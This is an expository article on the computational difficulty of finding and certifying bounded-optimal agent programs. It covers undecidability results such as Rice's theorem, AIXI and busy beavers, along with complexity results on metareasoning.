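# The computational hardness of finding or certifying a bounded-optimal agent program

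## What bounded optimality asks for, and the two problems it leaves

Bounded optimality is a standard of rational behaviour for agents with limited computing power. An agent meets it when its machine runs the program that does best, among all the programs the machine can run, in the environments the agent will face. The idea became current in artificial intelligence research in the mid-1980s, and Russell and Subramanian gave it a precise mathematical form in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They offered it as a replacement for the older ideal that an agent should always take the best available action, which no physical computer can satisfy outside trivial environments. To use the new standard, a designer has to find the best program and may also have to show that it is the best. There are several views of how hard these two problems are.

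A chess program on a clock shows where the older ideal fails. Suppose an ordinary personal computer plays tournament games against human grandmasters. In every position, with a given time left on each clock, some move has the highest expected score against those opponents, so the perfect move is well defined. A program could also search the game tree to its end for the move that secures the best result against perfect replies, but it would lose on time long before it finished. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational because it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started, perhaps after 10<sup>50</sup> times the time allowed. Its search takes no account of the clock.

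### Agent functions and agent programs

To account for computation time, Russell and Subramanian separate what an agent does from the program that produces the behaviour. At each time step 0, 1, 2 and so on, the agent receives a percept and emits an action. An agent function $f$ maps every percept history to an action, which may be null if the agent is still computing. An environment $E$ has a set of states, an initial state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines what the agent perceives of the state. In the chess example, the state includes the board, both clocks and whatever determines the opponent's next move.

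The machine $M$ is an interpreter. In one time step it takes a program $l$, the program's internal state $i_t$ and the current percept $o_t$, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action:

$$M(l, i_t, o_t) = (i_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Repeating this step turns the program into a complete agent function, written $\mathrm{Agent}(l, M)$, which includes the program's delays. If a program needs three steps to work out a reply, its agent function gives null actions at steps 0 and 1, and at step 2 gives an action that responds to the percept from step 0, even if the board has changed since. On a machine three times as fast, the same program implements a different agent function. Two programs with different code can also implement the same agent function.

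Most agent functions have no program that implements them on a given machine $M$. The paper calls the set of functions that do $\mathrm{Feasible}(M)$. Feasibility is stricter than computability because the program must return the right output at the right time, not just eventually.

What remains is a measure of success. A utility function $U$ assigns a number to each complete history of the environment's states. It states the designer's problem, and the program need not contain any representation of it. The value of a program is the utility of the history that results from running it:

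$$V(l, M, E) = U(\mathrm{effects}(\mathrm{Agent}(l, M), E))$$

Designers rarely know exactly which environment the agent will meet, so the definition allows a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments with a probability for each, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is then the probability-weighted average. With $\mathcal{L}_M$ for the set of programs that $M$ can run, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \mathrm{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

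Perfect rationality maximises the same value over all agent functions, including those that no program on $M$ implements. Metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good called type II rationality, requires the best combination of computations and resulting action for each decision. But choosing the computations also takes computation, and Russell and Subramanian note that this choice is often harder than the decision it serves. Bounded optimality removes this difficulty from the definition by evaluating the whole program, whose running time includes any reasoning about its own reasoning.

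A best program always exists when $\mathcal{L}_M$ is finite, because a finite set of values has a largest member. An infinite set may not have one, since the values could run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with no largest. The paper's example is a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is $2^{26}$ bits, or about 67 million, so the memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number about 20 million digits long. Only a small fraction of these programs play legal chess, and at least one of those must have the best expected score under tournament conditions.

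The argument proves that a best program exists without examining any program, so it doesn't show which one is best. Trying them all would mean estimating the expected score of every program, and no computer could get through more than a tiny fraction of them. Russell and Subramanian were "not yet ready to announce the identity" of the best chess program. They turned to much simpler machines, for which they could prove that a construction method works.

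### Finding a program and certifying it

Much of the disagreement about difficulty comes from running together four questions:

- What action should the agent take now? This is the agent's own decision problem.
- Does a program reach a given value $k$? For a program already in hand, the answer comes from evaluating $V$. For the machine as a whole, the question is whether any program in $\mathcal{L}_M$ reaches $k$.
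- Which program is best? This is the design problem.
- Is this particular program the best?

Finding the best program is closely tied to the question about values. Suppose a device could determine, for any opening string of bits and any $k$, whether some program that starts with those bits reaches value $k$. A designer could find the highest attainable value by binary search, then build the program one bit at a time, adding a 0 if some program that starts with the resulting string attains that value, and a 1 otherwise. For the 8-megabyte computer this takes roughly 67 million queries, far fewer than $2^{2^{26}}$. So almost all the difficulty of the design problem is in answering these queries.

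The last question on the list is different because proving that a program is the best requires establishing something about every other program in $\mathcal{L}_M$, whereas one better rival, with an evaluation of both, is enough to disprove it. A certificate is evidence attached to a program that lets someone check a claim about it with less computation than repeating the search would take. In general, there is no obvious candidate for a certificate of optimality. Sometimes a program's score is enough. For example, a chess program that won all its games would need no comparison with rivals, because no program can score higher. When the best attainable performance is below any such obvious maximum score, the designer needs some other proof that no rival does better.

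Finding and certifying are therefore separate problems. A training run might happen to produce the best program for its machine, with nobody able to tell. A mathematician might prove that no program can exceed a certain value without having a program that attains it.

### The classes of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Checking whether 300 named Facebook users are all friends with one another is easy because it takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair.

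*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the search for such a group to introduce the class NP. The problem is to decide, given the whole network and a group size, whether there is a group of that size in which everyone is friends with everyone else. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, but a "yes" has a short proof, the list of names. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

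In coNP problems, the "no" answers have short proofs. An example is whether every group of 300 users contains two people who are not friends, since a single group of 300 mutual friends proves that the answer is no. Pass and Sivakumar (2009), in *Lecture 5*, describe an NP problem as concerning whether *some* string has a certain property, and a coNP problem as concerning whether *all* strings do. Reversing the answers of a problem in P always yields another problem in P, but whether the same holds for NP is unknown. O'Connor (2023), in *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, explains that the obstacle is the idealised machine that defines NP, which accepts an input if just one of its possible computation paths accepts.

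The designer's questions are closely parallel. If an algorithm can evaluate $V$ in polynomial time, "does some program reach value $k$?" is in NP and "is this program the best?" is in coNP. The condition matters because evaluating a program over many environments and a long life can itself be very hard.

Combining "some" and "all" gives the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where the question is whether some choice makes a condition hold for all outcomes. For the formula "(x or y) and (x or not y)", the answer is yes, because setting x to true makes the formula true whatever the value of y. No known algorithm answers such questions in polynomial time as the number of variables on each side grows. A designer who wants a program that succeeds in every environment in a large set faces a question of this form.

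PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial amount but does not limit running time. One problem in PSPACE involves a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, one trying to make it true and the other false. The problem is to decide whether the player who moves first can force a win. A program can do this by working through every line of play, and it needs to remember only the line it is currently on. P lies inside both NP and coNP, these lie inside the second level of the hierarchy, and that level lies inside PSPACE. Theorists conjecture that all these classes differ.

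Undecidability is a different kind of barrier, because no amount of time or memory is enough to solve an undecidable problem. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If an algorithm always answered correctly, one could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code, then loops forever if the algorithm predicts that it will stop and stops if the algorithm predicts that it will loop. The algorithm would be wrong about that program, so no such algorithm exists. The argument requires an unlimited set of programs and inputs, because for any finite list of cases an algorithm could look up the answers in a correct table, even if nobody knows how to fill in that table.

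A reduction compares two problems by quickly translating every instance of one into an instance of the other with the same answer. For example, we can find 300 users of whom no two are friends by swapping friendship and non-friendship throughout the network and looking for 300 mutual friends. Any algorithm that finds mutual friends can therefore also find mutual strangers, so finding friends is at least as hard as finding strangers. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. The friends problem is NP-hard, and so are tens of thousands of others, including satisfiability, the problem of whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

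Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96 per cent. He had raised it by one point after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which concerns circuits that only add and multiply. Before that, he had lowered it by two points over the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT (satisfiability with three variables per clause) takes time exponential in the number $n$ of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. "Intractable" should therefore mean that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, not that solving it must take exponential time.

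The refutation has had no practical effect so far, at least for the version OpenAI published. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) calculates from that version's parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which covers any input a computer could store. Conversely, Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could hold while existing solvers and neural networks still perform well on the cases people care about.

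### What "harder" means when the inputs differ

The decision problem takes a situation as input, such as a chess position with the time remaining and a model of the opponent. The design problem takes a description of the machine, the environments with their probabilities, and the utility function, and its output is an entire program. Comparing their difficulty requires a reduction. If the environment presents a single situation and each of the machine's programs can only emit one fixed action, the best program is the one that emits the best action. Any method that solves design problems of this sort therefore also solves the decision problem, so design is at least as hard as decision. To call design strictly harder, one must also show that no reduction runs the other way, usually by placing the two problems in classes that theorists believe to be different.

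Such comparisons depend on how the input is written down. An environment with 30 on-off variables has about a billion states. An algorithm that visits each state once runs in linear time if the input is a table of all the states, and in exponential time if the input is a short description of the 30 variables.

The comparison also leaves out two practical matters. A designer may search once and install the result in an agent that makes millions of decisions, so even if the search is the harder problem, it can take less computation per decision. Complexity classes also describe families of problems whose inputs grow without limit, so a growth rate does not apply to a single instance such as chess on one particular 8-megabyte computer.

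There are four main views of the designer's prospects. The first is that whether a program is optimal cannot be decided, because Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to nearly every question about what programs compute. The second is that the problem may be decidable, but choosing the program is harder than making the agent's decision, so moving the work from agent to designer makes it harder. The third, Russell and Subramanian's own, is more hopeful. The designer runs the search only once and can keep it small, either by restricting the machine or by settling for asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows the program a machine faster or larger by a constant factor. The fourth is that a universal search can come close to the best program's performance without identifying that program.

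## First view: whether a program is optimal cannot be decided

The most pessimistic of the four views rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Optimality looks like such a property. If the theorem applies to it, no general method can check whether a program is optimal, however much computing power the designer has.

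### Rice's theorem and running time

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with the successor function, which adds one to a number. Infinitely many programs compute this function, some in roundabout ways, and no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it computes the function.

The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) presents this argument in programming terms. Suppose we have a checker for "computes the successor function" and want to know whether some program T halts. We write a new program that takes a number x, runs T, ignores the result, and returns x + 1. This program computes the successor function if T halts, and never returns anything if T runs forever. We could then use the checker to determine whether T halts,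 but no algorithm can do that for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

The same construction works for every property the theorem covers. If a program that never returns anything lacks the property, we replace "return x + 1" with a program that has it. Otherwise, we replace "return x + 1" with a program that lacks the property. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives a shorter proof, in which a program applies the supposed checker to its own code and then behaves like a program of the opposite kind.

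The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular ones. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) includes this caveat and applies the theorem to questions such as whether a program computes what an "intelligent moral machine" would compute. For example, a program consisting of the single instruction "return x + 1" clearly computes the successor function.

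A more serious gap, for bounded optimality, is that the theorem concerns only which function a program computes, not how long it takes. The proof depends on ignoring running time, because it counts the new program as a successor program even if T runs for a billion years first. A chess program with such a delay would lose every game on time. Some questions about running time are also easy to decide. For example, we can find out whether a program answers a given input within 1,000 steps by running it for that many steps.

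Andrea Asperti's *The Intensional Content of Rice's Theorem* (2008) extends Rice's theorem to some properties that depend on running time. It concerns sets of programs called complexity cliques. If a program belongs to such a set, so does every other program that computes the same function and whose running time grows at the same rate, ignoring constant factors. Asperti proved that an algorithm can decide membership in a complexity clique only if the clique is empty or contains all programs. It follows that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time. Later generalisations cover other facts about how a program runs, such as how its variables are related at a given point.

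Even these results do not quite cover bounded optimality, which depends on exact delays. A chess program that takes twice as long on every move belongs to the same complexity clique as the original but may lose games that the original would win. Showing that optimality is undecidable requires an argument about agents that always reply on time.

### Hiding the halting problem in the agent

Such an argument needs only a simple environment. Suppose an agent must press either a green button or a red button at every time step, forever. Green earns one point and red earns nothing. To keep the total finite, each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, so a point at step $t$ is worth $0.99^t$. An agent that always presses green scores 100, the highest possible score.

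For any Turing machine T, an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape for memory, we can build an agent program that keeps a copy of T's tape in its internal state. At each time step the program presses green if T has not yet halted and red if it has, then simulates one more step of T. A step of T consists of looking up one rule, writing one symbol and moving one square along the tape, so the program needs only a small, fixed amount of computation per time step and never replies late.

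If T never halts, the program always presses green and scores 100. If T halts after $n$ steps, the program presses green $n$ times and red from then on, and its score is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} 0.99^t = 100\,(1 - 0.99^n) < 100$$

The program is therefore optimal exactly when T never halts. An algorithm that could check whether any given program is optimal would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

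Finding an optimal program is trivial here, since "always press green" is one. The only difficulty is certifying other programs. If the program built from T is not optimal, running it for long enough will show this, because it will eventually press red, but no finite run can prove that it is optimal.

The argument needs both unlimited memory and an unlimited horizon. If the agent's life ends after a million steps, we can run the program for a million steps and see whether it ever presses red. An agent with only $b$ bits of memory has at most $2^b$ internal states. A program that has pressed green for more than $2^b$ steps must have returned to an earlier state, and because its percepts never change, it will repeat the same cycle and press green forever.

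Whether the score can be approximated also depends on how the designer adds up the points. With the 1 per cent discount, if T is still running after 10,000 steps, the program can fall short of the maximum by at most about $2 \times 10^{-42}$ points. Exact optimality remains undecidable, but the designer can calculate the score to any desired precision. If the score is instead the long-run average per step, the program scores 1 when T never halts and 0 when it does, so no algorithm can even approximate the score.

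### Hiding it in the environment

A second version puts T in the environment and makes finding the best program undecidable as well. The agent's machine can run only two programs, "go left" and "go right", which make a permanent choice between two doors at the first step. The left door gives the agent half a point at every step, while the right door gives it nothing while T is running and one point at every step once T has halted. The score is again the long-run average.

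"Go right" scores 1 if T halts and 0 if it doesn't, while "go left" scores 1/2 in either case. The designer has only two candidates, each a couple of words long, and one is certainly better. But no algorithm can always identify the better one from a description of the environment. Settling for a nearly optimal program doesn't help, because the wrong choice scores half a point less per step.

Limiting the agent's memory makes no difference in this version, since the unlimited memory belongs to the environment. The horizon still matters, because with the 1 per cent discount the right-hand door is worth more only if T halts within 68 steps, and the designer could simulate those steps.

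Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, used environments of this sort to measure how uncomputable an ideal agent is. AIXI is an idealised learning agent that Hutter had proposed fifteen years earlier. Because it does not know its environment, it assigns a weight to every environment whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is a standard of perfect rationality because its definition ignores how much computation its decisions require. The question is whether any program could choose the same actions as AIXI, even with unlimited time for each decision.

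Leike and Hutter proved that no program can compute AIXI's actions. Suppose one could. Then there is a computable environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives no reward as long as the agent does what the program prescribes, and gives full reward at every step after the first deviation. Because this environment is computable, AIXI assigns it a fixed positive weight $w$. AIXI's predictions about its own rewards become accurate with experience, so after enough unrewarded steps, its expected reward for continuing to follow the program falls below $w$. Its expected reward for deviating is at least $w$, because it gives that much weight to the environment that would then reward it fully. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

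Allowing a small shortfall $\varepsilon$ in expected reward makes the problem easier. Leike and Hutter showed that a near-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, meaning that an algorithm can revise its answer until it settles on the right one, without ever having to indicate that the answer is final. To get this result, they had to change how AIXI values the future. The original definition counted only the rewards in histories that go on for ever, and under it even near-optimal behaviour can fail to be limit computable.

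The problem is easier still when the environment is known. If the environment is computable and never stops producing percepts, and the discount is computable, an algorithm can compute near-optimal actions by calculating expected rewards up to a time after which the remaining rewards are too small to matter. Exactly optimal actions are still only limit computable, because two actions may have the same value. An algorithm can approximate both values ever more closely without confirming that they are equal, just as no finite run can confirm that the button-pressing agent scores exactly 100.

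Some of the negative results hold even when the agent's lifetime is finite. Leike and Hutter constructed a finite-lifetime version of AIXI in which any policy within 1/9 of the optimum would solve the halting problem. The construction works because their environments may run an unlimited search before producing the next percept, and may never produce it. An environment that always responds within a fixed amount of computation could not run such a search.

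Leike and Hutter also point out that the optimal policy for any one fixed lifetime is a finite table, so some program certainly computes it. The harder question is whether one algorithm can produce the right table for every lifetime. (Hutter's time- and length-limited version of AIXI, which the fourth view draws on, avoids the uncomputability by restricting which programs count.)

### No fastest program, and no proof that a program is shortest

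So far a best program has always existed. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 shows that there may be none when the score depends on running time and the machine can hold programs of any length. Blum proved that for any computable amount of speed-up, there is a function with yes-or-no values for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that amount on all but finitely many inputs. The new program can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end. The speed-up could be from $t$ steps to $\log_2 t$, for example, which turns a trillion steps into about 40.

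Blum's function is artificial. To compute its value on input $x$, one searches the first $x$ programs in a fixed list for one that finishes on $x$ within its own time limit. The limits are far tighter for programs further down the list. One then gives the function a value that differs from that program's output, and crosses the program off. Any program that computes the function must therefore exceed its limit on almost all inputs.

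The speed-up comes from skipping the slowest checks, which are those at the top of the list. A finite table can record which of the first 100 programs ever get crossed off, and on which inputs, so a program that contains this table does not need to check them. A table for the first 1,000 programs allows a further speed-up. The argument proves that the right tables exist but does not provide a way to compute them. If a designer rewards speed on large inputs, every program therefore has a better one, just as every value in the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on has a larger one after it.

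Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, from the 1970s, applies more directly to certificates. Suppose an agent's only task is to print one long string, and the designer deducts a tiny amount from its score for each bit in the program. The best program is then the shortest one that prints the string. Every string has such a program, so there are infinitely many shortest programs. Chaitin showed that any formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, can identify only finitely many of them.

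The proof uses a program that searches the system's theorems for one of the form "p is the shortest program that produces its output", where p is longer than the search program itself. If it finds one, it runs p and returns p's output. Suppose the search program is 5,000 bits long. If it found such a theorem, it would produce p's output with fewer bits than p, so the theorem would be false. Therefore, if the system proves only true statements, it cannot prove that any program longer than 5,000 bits is the shortest for its output.

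Chaitin's result is stronger than undecidability in one respect. Rice's theorem leaves open the possibility that every optimal program has a proof of its optimality, even though no single method finds the proofs. In Chaitin's case, a designer could have the best program installed and working, yet no proof of its optimality would exist within the chosen axioms. Stronger axioms would certify some further programs, but they too have a limit.

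### Finding without certifying: the busy beaver contest

The busy beaver contest, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962, shows how large the gap between finding an optimal program and certifying it can be in practice. For a given $n$, the winner is the Turing machine with $n$ states and two symbols that takes the most steps before halting when started on a blank tape. Machines that never halt are excluded. The winner's number of steps is called $S(n)$.

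There are finitely many contestants for each $n$, so a winner always exists. With five states, a machine's table has ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry either halts the machine or specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move and one of five states to enter, so it has 21 options. That gives $21^{10}$ machines, or 16,679,880,978,201. No algorithm can compute $S(n)$ for every $n$, because such an algorithm would let us solve the halting problem. We could run any machine with $n$ states for $S(n)$ steps, and if it was still running, we would know that it never halts.

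Finding the winner requires no insight. Aaronson points out in *Busy Beaver Updates* that one can run all the machines side by side, and each time one halts, it sets a new lower bound. Eventually the last machine that will ever halt does so, and by then the winner has appeared. But an observer can't tell that this has happened, because one of the machines still running might halt later.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describe the history of the five-state contest. A 1983 competition in Dortmund produced a machine that ran for 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that ran for 47,176,870. It was the winner, but nobody could prove it then. The computer scientist Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state contest after Radó called it "entirely hopeless", predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove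 it.

An online collaboration, begun two years earlier and made up mostly of people without academic positions, completed the proof in 2024. They had to show that every competing machine either halts sooner or never halts. They cut the number of cases to 181,385,789 by filling in each entry of a machine's table only when the machine first used it. One program detected the machines that fall into simple loops. For nearly all the others that never halt, they used programs that search for a set of configurations (each consisting of the state, the tape and the position on it) that includes the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and cannot be left by following the machine's rules. None of the general methods worked on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a repeating pattern only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps.

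Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified the whole argument, so the five-state winner now has a certificate that anyone with a computer can check. This came 35 years after the winner's discovery, partly because few people worked on the problem before 2022. The July 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR*, a monthly digest of research on the contest, reports that Marcelo Fornet later used Anthropic's Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, another proof checker, and that the last piece was translated on 25 July.

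The six-state contest is still open, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives its history. The best machine of 2022 ran for so many steps that the number can be written only as a tower of powers (10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on), about fifteen tens high. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys beat this record and then, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported, beat it again nine days later. The newer record is a tower whose height is itself a tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a third tower, about eight tens high.

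Progress on ruling out rivals has been fast in recent months. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of it to AI systems. The number of undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once, fell from 964 on 8 September 2026 to 797 at the end of the month and 608 on 30 October.

Some of the remaining machines may be much harder than the rest. One, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down. It halts only if the odd numbers in the sequence at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A simple probabilistic argument suggests that this never happens, but proving it would require solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers $n$ by $3n + 1$.

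Larger machines can encode other mathematical conjectures. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Proving the value of $S(25)$ would therefore settle the conjecture. They also mention a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

The usual axioms of mathematics, a version of set theory known as ZFC, are enough for nearly all mathematical arguments, but they cannot settle whether certain machines ever halt. One can build a machine that works through every possible proof from these axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot then prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the machine runs forever. It also cannot prove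 the value of $S(n)$ for machines of that size, since such a proof would settle whether this one halts.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* shows that the smallest known machine of this kind shrank from 7,910 states in 2016, in a construction by Adam Yedidia and Aaronson, to 432 in August 2025. Four further reductions in October 2026, most of them made with help from AI systems, brought it to 215 states on 21 October. ZFC therefore cannot settle the contest for 215 or more states. It can settle the contest for five states, and Aaronson has conjectured that the limit is 20 or lower. A 192-state machine appeared in November 2026, but as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted, it searches for contradictions in New Foundations, a different set theory, so it does not lower the 215-state bound for ZFC.

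The 215-state contest has finitely many contestants, and each one's table would fit in about 524 bytes, a tiny fraction of an 8-megabyte computer's memory. One of these machines is the winner, and a long enough search would reach it. But ZFC cannot prove that it is the winner. ZFC can prove how many steps any halting machine takes, so a proof that this machine wins would also yield a proof of the value of $S(215)$, which ZFC does not have. So even when the candidates are finitely many short programs, a certificate that one is the best is not guaranteed to exist if the programs can use unlimited time and memory. The main reply to this view is that real machines have limited time and memory, so the undecidability results do not apply to them directly.

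## Second view: choosing the program is harder than making the decision

The second view accepts that a real agent has finite memory and a deadline, so a long enough search through the programs it could run would find the best one. Its proponents argue that this search takes too much computation. If an agent lacks the resources to work out the best action, it has even less chance of working out the best way to choose an action. Having a designer do the search does not remove this work and may increase it.

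### The regress of deciding how to decide

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know. The digit follows from the definition of π, so under the theory this person must compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

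Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, opens with Savage's question and explains how the difficulty arises. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or an uncertain sum, which is nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent knows the rule but not which amount it implies. It could guess, test the number on a computer, or look for an approximate test that takes less computation. It has to choose among procedures as well as actions, and it may not know how long each procedure would take. It could investigate that too, perhaps by buying a book of algorithms, but then it has to decide whether the book is worth the price.

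This regress threatens any theory that requires an agent to make the best use of its deliberation, as Good's type II rationality does. If an agent chooses its actions imperfectly because finding the best one takes a lot of computation, it is odd to assume that it chooses its method of deliberation perfectly.

Lipman answers that the regress ends. We start with the set of actions and add every procedure the agent could use to reduce its uncertainty about them. Then we add every procedure for reducing its uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. Lipman proved that this construction, continued far enough, reaches a set that already contains every procedure for investigating its own members, so another level would add nothing. The agent then picks the option in this set that looks best to it.

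"Far enough" can mean beyond all the finite levels. For example, a procedure that runs one computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end belongs to no finite level. The finite levels are enough if the number of steps has a limit, as it would with a deadline, and if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty.

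This removes the paradox, but the difficulty remains. Lipman proves that a suitable set of options exists but doesn't show how to construct it. He also takes the agent's perception of its options as given, even when it is wrong. An agent that feels sure the 500-digit number is not prime will take the gamble, and on Lipman's account that choice is optimal even if the number is prime. A bounded-optimal program, by contrast, must actually perform well, so its designer has to find out which procedures work best.

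### Do constraints make optimisation harder?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues object that choosing an agent's program is harder than making the decision itself. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, quote their remark that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". A designer who accounts for an agent's limits has to weigh the quality of every decision against the computation needed to reach it, which an ordinary optimiser can ignore.

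Limits on an agent often make it harder to design, but not always. Consider a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable load that a rucksack can carry. If the goods are powders such as rice and flour, the problem is easy, because the hiker can pack them in order of value per kilogram until the rucksack is full. If the goods are items that must be packed whole, this becomes the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If the hiker may also take at most two items, the problem is easy again, because checking every pair takes little time. A claim that an agent's limits make design harder therefore needs a proof for those particular limits.

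### The complexity of metareasoning

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, gave such proofs for agents with limited time to deliberate. In their first example, a newspaper company receives the next day's orders by midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. An algorithm can improve the usable routes it already has, and the company knows exactly how much any amount of computing time would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company cannot find the best plan by allocating one hour at a time.

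The general problem is to decide whether a given amount of computing time is enough to reach a given total saving. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that this problem is NP-complete. They proved hardness by translating the knapsack problem into it. An item of weight $c$ and value $v$ becomes a computing task that saves nothing for the first $c$ hours, one unit per hour for the next $v$ hours, and nothing more after that. If the knapsack can carry a weight of $C$ and the load has to be worth $V$, the company gets $C + V$ hours and has to save $V$ units.

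Suppose the items are a tent (weight 3, value 4), a stove (weight 2, value 3) and a camera (weight 4, value 5). The rucksack can carry 5 and the hiker wants a load worth 7, so the hiker takes the tent and the stove. In the matching problem, the company has 12 hours to save 7 units. Spending 3 + 4 hours on the tent task and 2 + 3 hours on the stove task uses all 12 hours and saves 7 units. The tent and camera tasks would take 7 hours to start, leaving only 5 productive hours. In general, saving $V$ units takes $V$ productive hours, which leaves at most $C$ hours for the unproductive starts. The tasks that reach the target therefore correspond to items that fit in the rucksack and are worth enough, so a fast method for dividing computing time would solve every knapsack problem quickly.

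Complexity theorists call this kind of hardness weak because it appears only when the numbers involved are very large. If the newspaper company divides its time into whole minutes, it can make a table of the most it could save in one city, then two, then all three, for every number of minutes up to 300. Filling in the table takes fewer than 100,000 additions.

The hardness also disappears if returns diminish throughout, so that each extra minute spent on a city saves no more than the minute before. The company can then give each minute to the city where it saves the most. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that returns usually do not diminish throughout. Algorithms often begin with a setup phase that improves nothing, and some start improving again when they switch to a different kind of search.

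The newspaper example does not show that dividing the time is harder than the company's underlying task, because finding the best delivery routes is NP-hard too. A robot choosing where to dig gives a clearer comparison. It can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1. Site A has a 1/8 chance of gold worth 5, site B a 1/2 chance of silver worth 3, and site C a 1/2 chance of copper worth 2. The robot has five units of time for tests. The gold test takes two units and is right 14 times out of 15. The silver and copper tests take three and two units and are always right. The best policy is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold next, since copper would be worth less than the silver. If there is no silver, it should test for copper, which is much more likely than gold.

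After the tests, the decision is easy, because the robot digs where the expected value is highest. But choosing which test to do first is NP-hard in general. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this even when each action has at most one test, each test has two possible results, and every action is worth −1, 0 or 1. The proof again uses the knapsack problem, with the time a test takes as an item's weight and the test's small chance of revealing a good action as the item's value. The tests can also stand for steps of computation, provided that the agent can update its beliefs on the results with little computation. In such cases, choosing which steps to run is harder than choosing an action once they are done.

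Conitzer and Sandholm's strongest result concerns an agent that has to identify its situation. A robot stands at the edge of a gap, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A mistake destroys the robot, so it descends or jumps only when it is certain what the gap is. To find out, it can check whether it is inside a building, drop an object and listen for it to land, or see whether it can walk around the gap.

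Some answers are partly random. A staircase, for example, may be indoors or outdoors. With time for only one check, the robot should find out whether it is indoors, because only a staircase would be indoors. With time for two, it should drop the object first. If it hears the object land, it should then check whether it is indoors. Otherwise, it should try to walk around the gap. This policy has an expected value of 5/12, compared with at most 1/3 for any policy that starts with a different check, including the indoor check that is best when there is time for only one.

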